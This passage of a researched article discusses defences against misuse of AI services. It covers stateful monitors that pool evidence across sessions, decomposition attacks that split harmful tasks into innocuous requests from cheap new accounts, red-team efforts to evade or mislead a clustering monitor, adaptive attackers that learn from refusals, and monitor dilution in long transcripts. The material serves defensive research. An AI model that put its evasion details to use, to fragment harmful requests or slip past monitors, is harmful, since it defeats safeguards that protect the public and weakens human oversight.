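| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, set to match that recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

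The comparison at 1.47% is the cleanest because both monitors wrongly refuse the same share of harmless conversations, about 400 out of 27,200. At that rate, the stateful monitor catches roughly eleven more campaigns in every hundred than the standard one. In the last two rows, both monitors catch 85% of campaigns, but the standard monitor has to refuse about 2,450 harmless conversations to do so and the stateful one about 1,170.

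The standard monitor caught 55% of the ten-part campaigns, which is better than the argument for pooling might suggest. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, it would have caught about 14% if the fragments had looked exactly like harmless sessions. Many of the fragments must have looked suspicious alone, so this was a test of pooling moderately weak evidence. It doesn't show how the monitor would do against fragments as ordinary as two requests for team pay totals.

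The stateful monitor also detected attacks sooner. At 100 to 1, its more sensitive setting took 25.4 harmful steps to detect an attack at the slow end of the range (which Brown and colleagues call TTD99), compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. The gap of about 30% is partly due to recall, because the standard monitor caught only 68.3% of campaigns at the setting used for this comparison, and a missed campaign is counted at its full length. Still, Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor tended to intervene before an attack reached its most harmful stages, and the twelve or so extra steps a per-session monitor needs give an attacker considerably more opportunity to do harm.

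How well the results apply to a real service depends mostly on the amount of harmless traffic. Recall fell for both monitors as that traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows at very high volumes. A public service may have many thousands of harmless conversations for each one that belongs to a campaign, far more than the 100 tested. The benchmark's policy was also stricter than a real one, since it treated practice hacking exercises as forbidden. An operator that watches only its own agents may be closer to the tested conditions, because it has less traffic and can compare only agents that work on related tasks.

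### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Simulated attackers don't react to the monitor, so Brown and colleagues also recruited six people to attack it for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had the advantage of seeing the suspicion scores and the cluster each request joined, and they could wipe the monitor's memory.

The memory had two faults. First, related requests could be split across neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster held enough evidence and the review came late. The monitor now compares each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept raising false alarms about later requests, which hurt innocent users. Removing duplicates and passing on only the top-ranked entries reduced these false alarms. Per-session monitors can't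 have the second fault, since they keep no record of a mistaken suspicion after the session ends.

The red-teamers also attacked the second model directly with material meant to mislead it. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. A pooled monitor is more vulnerable to this attack than a per-session one, because text that an attacker leaves in one session can reappear when the model judges another.

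Pooling worked surprisingly well against ordinary jailbreaks, meaning attempts to talk a model out of a refusal within one conversation, although Brown and colleagues had not designed the monitor for these. People who try to break a safeguard tend to reuse what nearly worked, even after they change accounts, and the monitor examines the variants together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. As activity accumulated within the same conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Because only six people used the 1,159 IDs, activity was more alike across IDs than it would be among 1,159 strangers, so the effect is probably weaker in real use. It should still exist wherever one person keeps trying.

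Pooling evidence makes repeated tries less likely to succeed. With a 5% chance per try, twenty independent tries succeed at least once 64% of the time if the service doesn't pool evidence across them. If each try also doubles the likelihood ratio, and the service blocks the seeker when the ratio passes 100, the seeker gets seven tries and the chance of success falls to about 30%. Pooling doesn't help against a try that is likely to succeed at once, like the query to the reporting tool, because there are no earlier tries to count.

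### Counting failures across a whole site

An older method in computer security pools failures without first identifying who is responsible for them. Javed and Paxson applied it to password guessing at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013). Attackers had spread their guesses over many machines, so each machine failed to log in only a few times and looked like a person who had forgotten a password. Javed and Paxson counted failures across the whole laboratory instead of machine by machine.

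They divided the site's login attempts into blocks of 100, whoever had made them, and counted the failures in each block. In normal times the average was 7. They wanted to detect a rise of 10, to 17 failures per block, and used a cumulative sum:

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+Y_n-7-5)$$

Here $Y_n$ is the number of failures in block $n$, and the extra 5, half of the rise they were looking for, keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. A normal block lowers the total by 5, though never below zero, and a block with 17 failures raises it by 5. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 20, so a steady attack at that level sets it off after about five blocks, or roughly 50 wrong guesses, even if no single block looks alarming.

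This meets the condition on selection, because it counts every login, including the successful ones. It also accounts for differences between people, unlike the calculation against Lucia de Berk. If each attempt failed independently with a probability of 7%, the number of failures per block would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. The real figure was 4.24, because some users are more forgetful than others and a person who has just failed is likely to fail again. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the failure rate itself varies. Their model predicts one false alarm per 3,720 blocks, or about one every two years at the site's five blocks a day. They put the expected total for eight years at 16, although that rate implies about four. When they ran the detector on data with the attacks removed, it raised 12 false alarms.

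An alarm shows only that something is wrong at the site. Javed and Paxson first removed the machine with the most failures and checked whether the alarm persisted. In about three quarters of cases it didn't, which meant that a single source was responsible. To find the participants in the remaining cases, they ruled out anyone who had previously logged in successfully from the same machine under the same username, then searched the rest for machines that had targeted the same servers or usernames. They did part of this by hand.

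Over eight years the detector found 99 apparent attack periods. Nine were false alarms, and the other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns. The procedure identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly flagged 37 innocent ones. A monitor that counted each machine's failures on a single server would have missed all 35 campaigns. Many would have been easier to detect with a monitor that counted each machine's activity across the whole network, but that monitor would still have missed a few. In one of those few, 1,734 machines each made fewer than six attempts an hour. Two campaigns got in, and the laboratory seems not to have noticed one of them at the time.

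### Counting refusals

A service could run the same calculation on refusals, with requests in place of logins. But refusals are much rarer than mistyped passwords. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At 0.05%, a block needs 14,000 exchanges to average seven refusals.

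A service with 14 million exchanges a day would have 1,000 blocks a day. To set off an alarm like the laboratory's, a campaign would have to add ten refusals to each of five consecutive blocks, or 50 refusals in about seven minutes. If it spread the same 50 over a day, it would add one refusal to every twentieth block, and the count would not change noticeably. A service-wide count can therefore detect a sudden burst of refusals, but not a seeker who spreads requests over time.

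A narrower count works better, because a company that gets two refusals a week on its payroll table will notice ten, no matter who made the requests or how many instances were involved. A public service could keep separate counts for narrow subjects, perhaps using clusters like those in the stateful monitor. It would have to expect innocent surges, since a news story can prompt thousands of people to ask the same forbidden question on the same afternoon. Agents would also produce bursts, because one may retry several times in a minute after an access error. Javed and Paxson's check deals with these retries by testing whether the alarm would still go off without the session that had the most refusals. Existing permissions can serve the same purpose as the past logins they used, since an account that already has permission for the subject can usually be cleared.

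The normal refusal rate also changes whenever the safeguard does. Suppose a monitor's baseline was set using the older classifier's rate of 0.38%, or seven refusals in about 1,840 exchanges. After the switch to 0.05%, the same number of exchanges would produce about one refusal, so a campaign could add six per block before the count returned to the old average. The service would have to measure its baseline again after each update to the model or the classifier, and AI companies update both far more often than people's password-typing errors change.

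One advantage of refusals as a signal is that splitting a request doesn't get rid of them. In the 2025 tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the harmful questions when asked directly and 48.3% of the fragments, so it declined roughly half of the fragments. A per-session monitor would treat each of those as a successful refusal, while a count of refusals for the subject would show a run of them. The signal weakens as seekers learn which fragments pass, and it disappears if the service would answer every fragment.

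The payroll case produces only one refusal, and an office could not tolerate a threshold low enough to react to that. A search that starts from the refusal might catch it. After the database refuses to give out individual salaries, the monitor could check for a day or so whether they reach the same budget by any other route. Inside one company, that would turn up a handful of queries, and someone could read them all. On a public service, thousands of people may ask about the same subject in the day after a refusal, and the monitor would need to tell which of them, if any, was asking on behalf of the person who had been refused.

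## The case that pooling fails when accounts cannot be linked

A public service has only its own records to show who is asking on behalf of someone it refused, and Sun and colleagues argue that these records aren't enough. Their hypothetical defender has the complete history of requests, correct labels for all the accounts the service can link, unlimited computing power, and perfect knowledge of what each request would help someone do. The only thing the defender doesn't know is who combines the answers after they leave the service.

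### Two situations with the same log

Suppose one manager asks the reporting tool for a team's salary total for March, and another asks for the April total. Together, the two totals reveal the salary of someone who left the team. The managers may be writing separate reports, or they may compare the figures over lunch. The tool's log is the same in both cases, including the accounts and the times. A rule based only on the log must therefore make the same decisions in both, so it will either allow the managers to work out the salary or refuse people who are doing their jobs.

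Sun and colleagues distinguish visible groups, access coalitions and matched controls. A *visible group* is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing, routing or other metadata. An *access coalition* is whoever can collect a set of answers in one place, so it corresponds to the seeker. The managers who meet for lunch form two visible groups but one access coalition. A *matched control* is a harmless request for the same thing an attacker needs, as when a manager asks for the March total to make a forecast and never sees April's.

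One apparent user can also be many people. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, intermediaries that forward their customers' requests to AI companies, often under one shared credential. None of the five open-source relay programs it tested tied each customer to a separate credential by default. All the customers of such a relay can look like one user to the AI company, so a monitor that pooled their requests would combine evidence about unrelated people.

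The log can't separate the two situations. If everything the service can see is the same in both, along with any random numbers its monitor uses, then the monitor makes the same first decision in both. The history before the second request is therefore also the same, and so on to the end of the log. The same is true of a more capable monitor, because its embeddings, suspicion scores, draft answers and internal activations all derive from the same requests.

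This rules out certainty but still allows a good guess. Three new accounts that ask for three complementary pieces within ten minutes are more likely to be one seeker than three old accounts that ask in different months, and Sun and colleagues accept that such patterns can reveal a coalition. How much the patterns help depends on how often harmless users produce them. For their main calculations, Sun and colleagues assume role exchangeability, which means that nothing visible makes any one of the matched requests more likely than the others to be the attacker's. Every request then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so pooling them doesn't help.

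### The cost of stopping a single attempt

Suppose a harmful task needs several pieces, and the attacker sends one request for each. For each piece, other people send $c$ matched controls, harmless requests that the defender can't tell apart from the attacker's, where $c$ can differ between pieces. The only sure way to block the attacker's request for a piece is to block all $c+1$ requests, including the $c$ harmless ones. Since one missing piece is enough to prevent the task, the defender should block the piece with the fewest matched controls.

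Call that smallest number $d_h$ for task $h$, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers over all the protected tasks. If the defender is willing to block $B$ matched controls on average during a campaign, the lowest attack success rate (ASR) it can achieve is

$$\text{ASR}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

This rate is for the task the defender protects least well. A defender limited to half of $D$ can reduce it to 50% by tossing one coin before the campaign. If the coin lands heads, the defender blocks the chosen piece of every task for everyone, and otherwise blocks nothing.

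Sun and colleagues work this out for a set of 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, about four per task. In the balanced version, each piece has exactly one matched control, so $D=91$. To stop every attack, the defender has to deny everyone roughly one piece in four, which means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests (24.93%). If a service will block only 1% of the matched controls, or 3.65 of them, attacks succeed 96% of the time.

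### The cost of stopping retries

If the seeker can try each piece up to $R$ times, the defender has to refuse all $R$ attempts. Harmless users who want the same piece will also try again, and the defender has to refuse them just as often. The lowest achievable success rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\beta}{d\,\bigl(R-(R-1)\beta\bigr)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of matched requests that the service blocks, counting retries. Each task has a piece that the fewest harmless users want, and $d$ is the sum of the shares of harmless users who want those pieces. In the balanced case, $d=91/365$. When $\beta$ is 1%, attacks succeed about 96% of the time with one attempt per piece, 98% with two and 99% with five.

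Part of that rise comes from how the formula counts harm. A harmless user who meets five refusals adds five blocks to the total, so a service that keeps to 1% of requests can turn away only about 0.2% of people when $R$ is five. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts people. If $f$ is the share of harmless users who never get an answer, then

$$\text{ASR}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{f}{d}\right)$$

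and the number of attempts no longer matters. A service prepared to turn away 1% of harmless users completely would keep attackers at 96% however often they retried. But it would have to be consistent, and refuse at eleven o'clock whatever it refused at ten, to every account.

### What each side learns from a refusal

Retries do more damage in practice because the seeker learns from them which versions of the request get refused and which get answered.

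The service learns nothing comparable from its own refusals, because it never sees how the answers would have been used. If a harmless user and a malicious one both give up, they leave the same trace, and the same is true if both rephrase and try again. The service therefore can't work out what share of its refusals were correct, even after a million of them.

Let $r_i$ be the probability that the most successful version of a request for piece $i$ gets through. If attempts are independent, a seeker who has found that version for every piece succeeds with probability

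$$\prod_i\left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right]$$

If each attempt at a piece has an even chance of succeeding, someone who needs four pieces gets them all about 6% of the time with one attempt per piece and about 88% of the time with five. As the number of attempts $R$ grows, the chance of getting every piece approaches certainty unless $r_i$ is zero for some piece. Under role exchangeability, setting $r_i$ to zero means never giving that piece to harmless users either.

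Sun and colleagues tested whether a seeker could learn this much in a limited number of tries. They used a standard learning algorithm whose only feedback was whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that didn't adapt.

A service could try to get the missing information from another source, as Javed and Paxson did with past logins. For example, it could invite people to appeal a refusal, and harmless users might submit an employer's letter or a professional registration. Appeals help the service identify harmless users only if harmful users would find it harder to make the same appeal convincingly.

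### Refusals that reveal the secret

A refusal can also reveal the protected information itself. Database researchers encountered this problem when they tried to let people query private records without exposing any individual. They usually used an auditor, a program that refuses a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one person's value.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, uses an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim to show how a refusal can reveal private data. A user asks for the sum of three people's numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be below 5, because then the sum would be less than 15. If it were above 5, the answer would be safe, since the user wouldn't know whose number it was. The auditor therefore has a reason to refuse only if the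 largest is exactly 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

A refusal can also help a user work out protected values from a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then answers an ordinary question by saying that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. An auditor that records its answers but ignores its refusals would miss this.

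In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed an auditor that decides whether to answer a new query using only that query and the past queries and answers, not the new query's true answer. The user already has everything the auditor uses and could predict its decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the first example, the auditor would refuse to give the largest number whatever the numbers were, because all three might be 5. The drawback is that it refuses many questions whose answers would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) instead describes an auditor that takes into account what each refusal reveals when judging later queries.

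AI agents can make the same mistake. If an assistant with access to a confidential list of planned redundancies answers "no" when asked about colleagues who aren't on the list, but declines to comment on those who are, its refusals reveal who is on the list. To keep the list confidential, it has to decline to comment on every colleague, including those who aren't on it.

Simulatable auditing still depends on knowing which earlier answers the user has. Two colleagues can each have a clean history and share their results. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists collusion as one of the two main problems with refusing queries. The other is the computing needed to keep track of past queries. The auditor could treat all users as one person who remembers everything, but it would then refuse many people because of answers they had never seen.

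### Tests on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues measured how large that burden is for AI services. They generated synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks that commercial models refuse outright, ran them only in a local sandbox, and built an attack that splits each task into requests a service would answer. The attack could complete 262 of the 491 tasks. The main set consists of the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched controls, meaning harmless requests whose answers passed the same automated tests as the answer to the attack request. There were 11,393 matched controls in total. The background traffic came from a collection of 1.5 million ordinary requests.

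The ten policies they tested included one with no defence and eight that a service could run. The eight included an adaptation of the monitor by Brown and colleagues and a version of TwinGate, an earlier defence by Sun et al. (2026). The tenth policy had an answer key showing which piece each request provides. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked no more than 1% of matched controls and no more than 0.5% of background requests.

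On the main test tasks, the best practical monitor within both limits let 97.64% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. On 11 families of tasks that the defences had never seen, every policy within the limits let at least 99% succeed. When Sun and colleagues tested those families with all the matched controls they had, one retry raised the figure to 100%.

The policies with extra information help explain why. All figures in this table are for a single attempt. The figures for separate records come from the unseen families, and the others come from the main test tasks.

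| What the defender has | Attacks that succeed | Matched controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request history, best practical monitor within both limits | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Answer key, with one shared record for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| Answer key, with a separate record for each visible group | 100% | 0% |
| Answer key, plus knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

A defender that keeps one shared record for all accounts stops every attack, but it treats unrelated users as if they were working together. If it keeps a separate record for each account, it blocks nobody, because the attacker sends each piece from a new identity and no single record looks complete. If the defender knows who combines the answers, it stops every attack without blocking any harmless requests. Understanding the requests better can't substitute for knowing this, since the defender in the last three rows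 already understands them perfectly.

The practical monitors were barely more likely to block an attacker than a harmless user who wanted the same thing. The ratio between the two block rates, which is the likelihood ratio a block provides, had a median of 1.028 over 1,381 settings tested on the unseen families. A monitor that pooled such blocks would need 167 independent blocks from the same seeker to reach a combined ratio of 100, but each attack had only a handful of pieces.

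### When harmless users are recognisable

Misuse is much easier to detect if harmless users keep coming back in groups that the service recognises. For example, if a company's finance team has asked the reporting tool for pay totals every month for years, a request from an account that has never asked before stands out, even if its wording is ordinary.

Sun and colleagues analyse a rule that exploits this. For one necessary piece of each task, the service blocks the first request from any group it hasn't seen before. In the most favourable arrangement, all the harmless requests for a piece come from one established group, so the rule blocks one harmless request per task. It then blocks 91 of 11,393 matched controls, or 0.80%, and stops every attack that uses new identities and doesn't retry. If every harmless user is also new to the service, stopping every attack means blocking 17.54% of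 the controls.

Real services probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Sun and colleagues simulated many ways of dividing harmless users into groups and allowed the rule to block 1% of matched controls. In one large set of simulations, attacks had a median success rate of 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how recognisable a service's harmless users are, and Sun and colleagues had no data on this from a real service.

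*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) presents a method for finding accounts that repeatedly take part when a platform's ratings become distorted, and tests it by adding simulated manipulators to real Amazon reviews. The method relies on manipulators reusing their accounts, and the paper warns that it may fail against one-off attacks and disposable identities.

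Retries remove most of the advantage of recognising users if the service limits the share of requests it blocks. In the most favourable arrangement, with blocking limited to 1% of requests, attacks succeed 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. Practical monitors did worse. In a check that the benchmark could register a successful defence, two simple monitors held the average attack success rate to 8.75% and 0% on the first attempt, but the rates rose to 98.75% and 98.88% after one retry.

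### How realistic the assumptions are

The result depends on the assumption that attack requests look like harmless ones, which the experiment built in and so couldn't test. Sun and colleagues assigned the attacker's role to each of the matched requests in turn, so wording couldn't reliably identify the attacker. This precaution was justified because all the matched controls began with the same 162 characters, which the original attack requests lacked. A simple word-based classifier used this difference to separate the two almost perfectly. After they deleted the shared text, the classifier did no better than chance.

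Sun and colleagues kept only tasks in which a model would answer every fragment, and for the main set they also required ten harmless equivalents for each fragment. Pooling should do worst on these tasks. The results show that such campaigns are possible, but not how common they are. Real fragments are often less ordinary than these, and in the tests by Brown and colleagues even the monitor without a memory caught many campaigns.

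The number of harmless people who want the same thing also matters. When the unseen tasks had only one matched control for each attack request, attacks against one monitor succeeded about 40% of the time on the first attempt and 84% of the time within five attempts. Thousands of programmers might want a function that reads a file, but far fewer people have an innocent need for an unusual step in making a pathogen more transmissible, so a service can be stricter about requests for that step.

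This also affects how to read the 1% limit, which Sun and colleagues apply to matched controls, not to all traffic. In one of their tests, matched controls made up 0.061% of harmless requests. At that share, the answer key with one shared record stops every single-attempt attack while blocking less than 0.02% of all harmless traffic. One practical monitor could do the same while blocking about 0.09%, although only with a threshold chosen after the fact. Sun and colleagues warn that these percentages make the defence look less disruptive than it is. They are right about ordinary security work, where professionals would have a quarter or more of their requests blocked. For a narrow subject with catastrophic risks, a company could reasonably decide that the protection is worth that disruption.

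The assumption that new identities are free is nearly true for many online services. Researchers at Cambridge tracked the prices of the text-message codes that platforms use to confirm that a new account is linked to a real phone. According to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), throwaway numbers typically cost less than 30 US cents each. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices as low as 8 cents. In the tests on unseen tasks with up to five attempts per piece, the average campaign used only 5.42 identities even against the monitor that blocked the most requests, which would cost about $1.60 at 30 cents each.

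The University of Cambridge reports that prices are high in Japan and Australia, though, because SIM cards are expensive there and rules require photo identification. This suggests that services and governments can make new identities expensive. An AI company that also requires a payment card or a verified organisation fits the assumption less well than a social network that asks only for a phone number.

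The assumption that the defender can't see how anyone uses the answers fits a company that sells access to a model, since the text leaves its systems, but it fits an operator running its own agents much less well. In the payroll case, the employer owns the budget file and can see that both copies of the agent wrote to it. Sun and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover records of what happened to an answer after its release.

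The test materials also limit how far the figures apply. All the tasks were synthetic programming exercises, and several of the monitors used a judge with about two billion parameters because a larger one would have cost too much to run. A current frontier model might notice clues that this judge missed, but only where clues existed, and the results with the answer key show that even perfect recognition would not have been enough.

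### Evidence and limits from outside the log

Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence has to either use information that the request log doesn't contain or restrict what people can do with the answers. Information about who is asking might come from reliable links between accounts, from payment, or from a reputation that takes time to build. All of these make access harder for unknown users, including harmless ones who are new or want to remain anonymous.

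Some designs try to limit requests without identifying anyone. *STAR* (2026) presents a rate-limiter that caps each client's requests without letting the service link those requests to one another, and gives AI services that handle sensitive health questions as one possible use. Such a cap limits retries, which could preserve the advantage of recognisable users, but it would do little against a patient seeker who needs few pieces. The attacks on unseen tasks took an average of 3.45 requests when nothing blocked them, and no useful service could set its cap that low. The cap also has to apply to each person rather than each account, because a seeker who can open a second account gets a second allowance.

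A service can also reduce what combined answers reveal without knowing who is combining them. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) does this for systems that search private documents on a model's behalf. The system adds random noise to its search scores, which puts a mathematical limit on what any group of accounts up to a fixed size can learn together. The guarantee fails if the group is larger than that. The check on group size is only empirical and covers three query patterns.

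Noise would work well for the team totals. If the reporting tool shifted each total by a random amount of up to a few thousand, managers could still plan their budgets, but the difference between March and April would no longer reveal the salary of the person who left. The tool would have to return the same shifted total every time, or a seeker could ask repeatedly and average out the noise. Noise wouldn't work for programming help, where a slightly wrong answer is useless to everyone.

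For agents and code, Sun and colleagues suggest narrower permissions, restricted tools and sandboxes, which limit what a seeker can do with the finished result. They also ask anyone who claims that a stateful monitor works to report what it groups requests by, why those groups should correspond to seekers, what happens after a block, and how much money or effort a new identity or another attempt takes.

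## Does a monitor with a longer memory notice more?

A service that knows which sessions belong together still has to decide how much of them its monitor should read. So far, a longer memory has helped mainly when something picks out the relevant parts before the language model reads them. Extra history would be harmless if models ignored everything irrelevant in it, but they don't do this perfectly.

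### Three readers of the same sessions

The most direct test is CSTM-Bench, which Azarafrooz released in April 2026. In each case an agent has a role with a written policy that determines whether somebody broke the rules. A support assistant, for example, must never share credentials. The benchmark has two sets of cases, each with 26 attacks, 14 easy harmless cases of routine work, and 14 hard harmless cases whose overall shape resembles an attack. In one kind of hard case, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing.

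Three readers judge every case, and all of them use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The per-session reader looks at one session at a time, and flags the case if any session breaks the policy.
- The full-log reader gets every incoming message from every session in a single prompt, in the order they arrived.
- The buffer reader gets at most 50 messages, which a simple filter has selected.

The filter learns beforehand what permitted requests look like for the role. It turns example sentences into lists of numbers and records their average $\mu$ and their spread $\Sigma$. It then scores each incoming message $x$ by its distance from those examples:

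$$s(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The filter keeps a message if it is more unusual than about 90% of the permitted examples. The reader sees the most unusual messages first.

For the second set, Azarafrooz had another model reword the attack sessions so that each would look innocent on its own. The harmless cases are the same in both sets.

| Reader | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms, easy harmless cases | False alarms, hard harmless cases |
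|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 21% | 64% |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0% | 50% |
| Buffer of 50 | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0% | 21% |

On the first set, the reader with no memory caught the most attacks, because every attack was recognizable from at least one session. But judging each session separately also led to false alarms. The harmless cases have about 17 sessions each, which gives this reader about 17 chances to make a mistake, so an error rate of about 1.4% per session would be enough to produce false alarms in 21% of the easy cases.

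The rewording targeted the per-session reader, so that reader's fall from 26 to 14 was largely a result of the test's design. The full-log reader's fall from 23 to 13 is more informative. Reading all the sessions together is supposed to catch attacks in which no single session looks wrong, but the full-log reader caught only 5 of the 12 attacks that the per-session reader missed, and it missed 6 that the per-session reader caught. A service that ran both and acted on either alarm would catch 19 attacks, as many as the buffer reader catches alone, but would raise false alarms on at least 64% of the hard cases. All three readers together catch 21. The five they miss include one attack that passes work through a subagent and one in which several agents coordinate tacitly.

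No attack in the benchmark has more than 40 messages, so the 50-message buffer never fills up, and its small size can't explain its success. The gain must come from the filter that discards ordinary messages, the order of the remaining messages, or the different instructions that the buffer reader received. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

The buffer looks promising, but the benchmark is too small to prove that it is better. On the reworded set, the buffer reader and the full-log reader disagree about eight attacks, and the buffer reader is right about seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The cases are also synthetic, all the readers come from one model family, and Azarafrooz did not tune their prompts.

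The benchmark also doesn't test memory of refusals. The readers receive users' messages but not the agent's answers, so they have no record of whether it refused anything. In the payroll case, a query about staff costs is normal for someone in finance, and the filter would probably drop it. Something similar happened with an attack in which the requester's identity changed between sessions. The full-log reader detected the attack, but the buffer reader didn't. Azarafrooz attributes the miss to the filter no longer ranking the revealing messages highly enough.

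### Dilution

The full-log reader had every message in its context, since the longest case held about 133,000 tokens and the model can read a million. Azarafrooz calls the problem *dilution*, meaning that evidence has less effect on a model's verdict when a lot of harmless material surrounds it. In the six attacks that the per-session reader caught and the full-log reader missed, the same model flagged a session when it read that session alone but not when it read the whole log.

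Some of this may be justified, because one odd session in 25 is weaker evidence than one odd session out of one. For the same reason, seven odd sessions in 70 can point towards an ordinary user. The full-log reader also raised fewer false alarms, so perhaps it needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm. CSTM-Bench can't separate these explanations, because Azarafrooz did not set the readers to the same false-positive rate.

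Monitors also miss actions that are dangerous in any context. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, put such actions into long transcripts of coding agents. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed them 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than in the original transcripts. Actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to catch. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor that did not reason at length caught only 5%, although Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

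These were single long sessions, but a monitor that joins many short sessions into one prompt faces the same difficulty. The difficulty may be greater there, since Martin and Roger tested only actions that take up a short stretch of the transcript and suspect that behaviour spread over all of it would be harder to catch. Their remedies worked in part. Reminding the monitor after every tool call what to look for helped with obvious actions but not with subtle ones. Running the monitor repeatedly during the session also helped, because it could catch actions while they were recent.

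Length can also produce the opposite error. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, asked seven Claude models to rate on a five-point scale how suspiciously an agent handling bank transfers behaved. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could rate harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. Yang and colleagues then had one model read everything and write a short ledger of relevant facts, and a second model judge only the ledger. Beyond 50,000 tokens, this raised the average difference between the ratings of harmful and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

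Yang and colleagues helped the first model build the ledger by giving it separate instructions on what to extract for each kind of violation. Even so, when an agent split a forbidden payment into several smaller ones, the second model sometimes failed to flag them because the ledger listed them too neutrally. A ledger of the two team totals for March and April would probably have the same problem, since a monitor could read both totals and miss that the difference between them is somebody's salary.

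Longer transcripts don't make every monitor worse. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, lengthened agent sessions from 2 turns to 64 and found that only two of seven models got worse, by up to 39 percentage points, while the others stayed level or improved. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests a system called Sauron, which checks an agent's work by querying the parts of the transcript it needs. Putting the full transcript in its context instead raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.01 at three times the cost. Taking away its access to the transcript lowered the score by 0.15. Sauron investigates over many turns, which may protect it from a weakness that appears when a model must reach its verdict in one reading.

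So history is valuable, but reading all of it in a single pass is a poor way to use it. Brown and colleagues avoid this by clustering related requests before a second model reads any of them. Xu also cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over a series of code changes. Monitors that only saw more past changes were still easy to evade, but adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

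### TwinGate

Most of these monitors accumulate suspicion without carrying earlier decisions forward. The closest published method to carrying a refusal forward comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*. It compares each new request with everything the service has recently received, from any account:

1. Two small models each turn the request into a list of numbers. The first list, $s_t$, represents its literal meaning, and the second, $z_t$, represents its apparent purpose.
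2. TwinGate finds the earlier request with the most similar literal meaning. If the similarity $\max_j (s_t\cdot s_j)$ is above a threshold, it treats the two as the same request and repeats its earlier decision, whether that was to answer or to refuse.
3. Otherwise it finds the earlier request with the most similar purpose. If $\max_j (z_t\cdot z_j)$ is above a second threshold, it blocks the new request. If not, it lets the request through.

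Only step 2 applies an earlier decision to a new request. In step 3, TwinGate will block a request because it resembles one that TwinGate already answered, since two fragments of the same harmful goal may both look innocent. The first fragment of an attack therefore normally gets through.

The model behind $z_t$ has to recognise a shared purpose in requests that may have no words in common. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 6,900 harmful goals and tested it on goals that were not in the training set. The training pulled the fragments of each goal towards one another and towards the original goal, and pushed harmless requests away from them. When they left out the original goals, the fragments had no common point to cluster around, and performance fell substantially.

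In tests, TwinGate caught about 77% of campaigns and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Its first block came at request 2.65 on average, so a seeker typically had one or two answers by then. Requiring two similar earlier requests before a block reduced the share of campaigns caught to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

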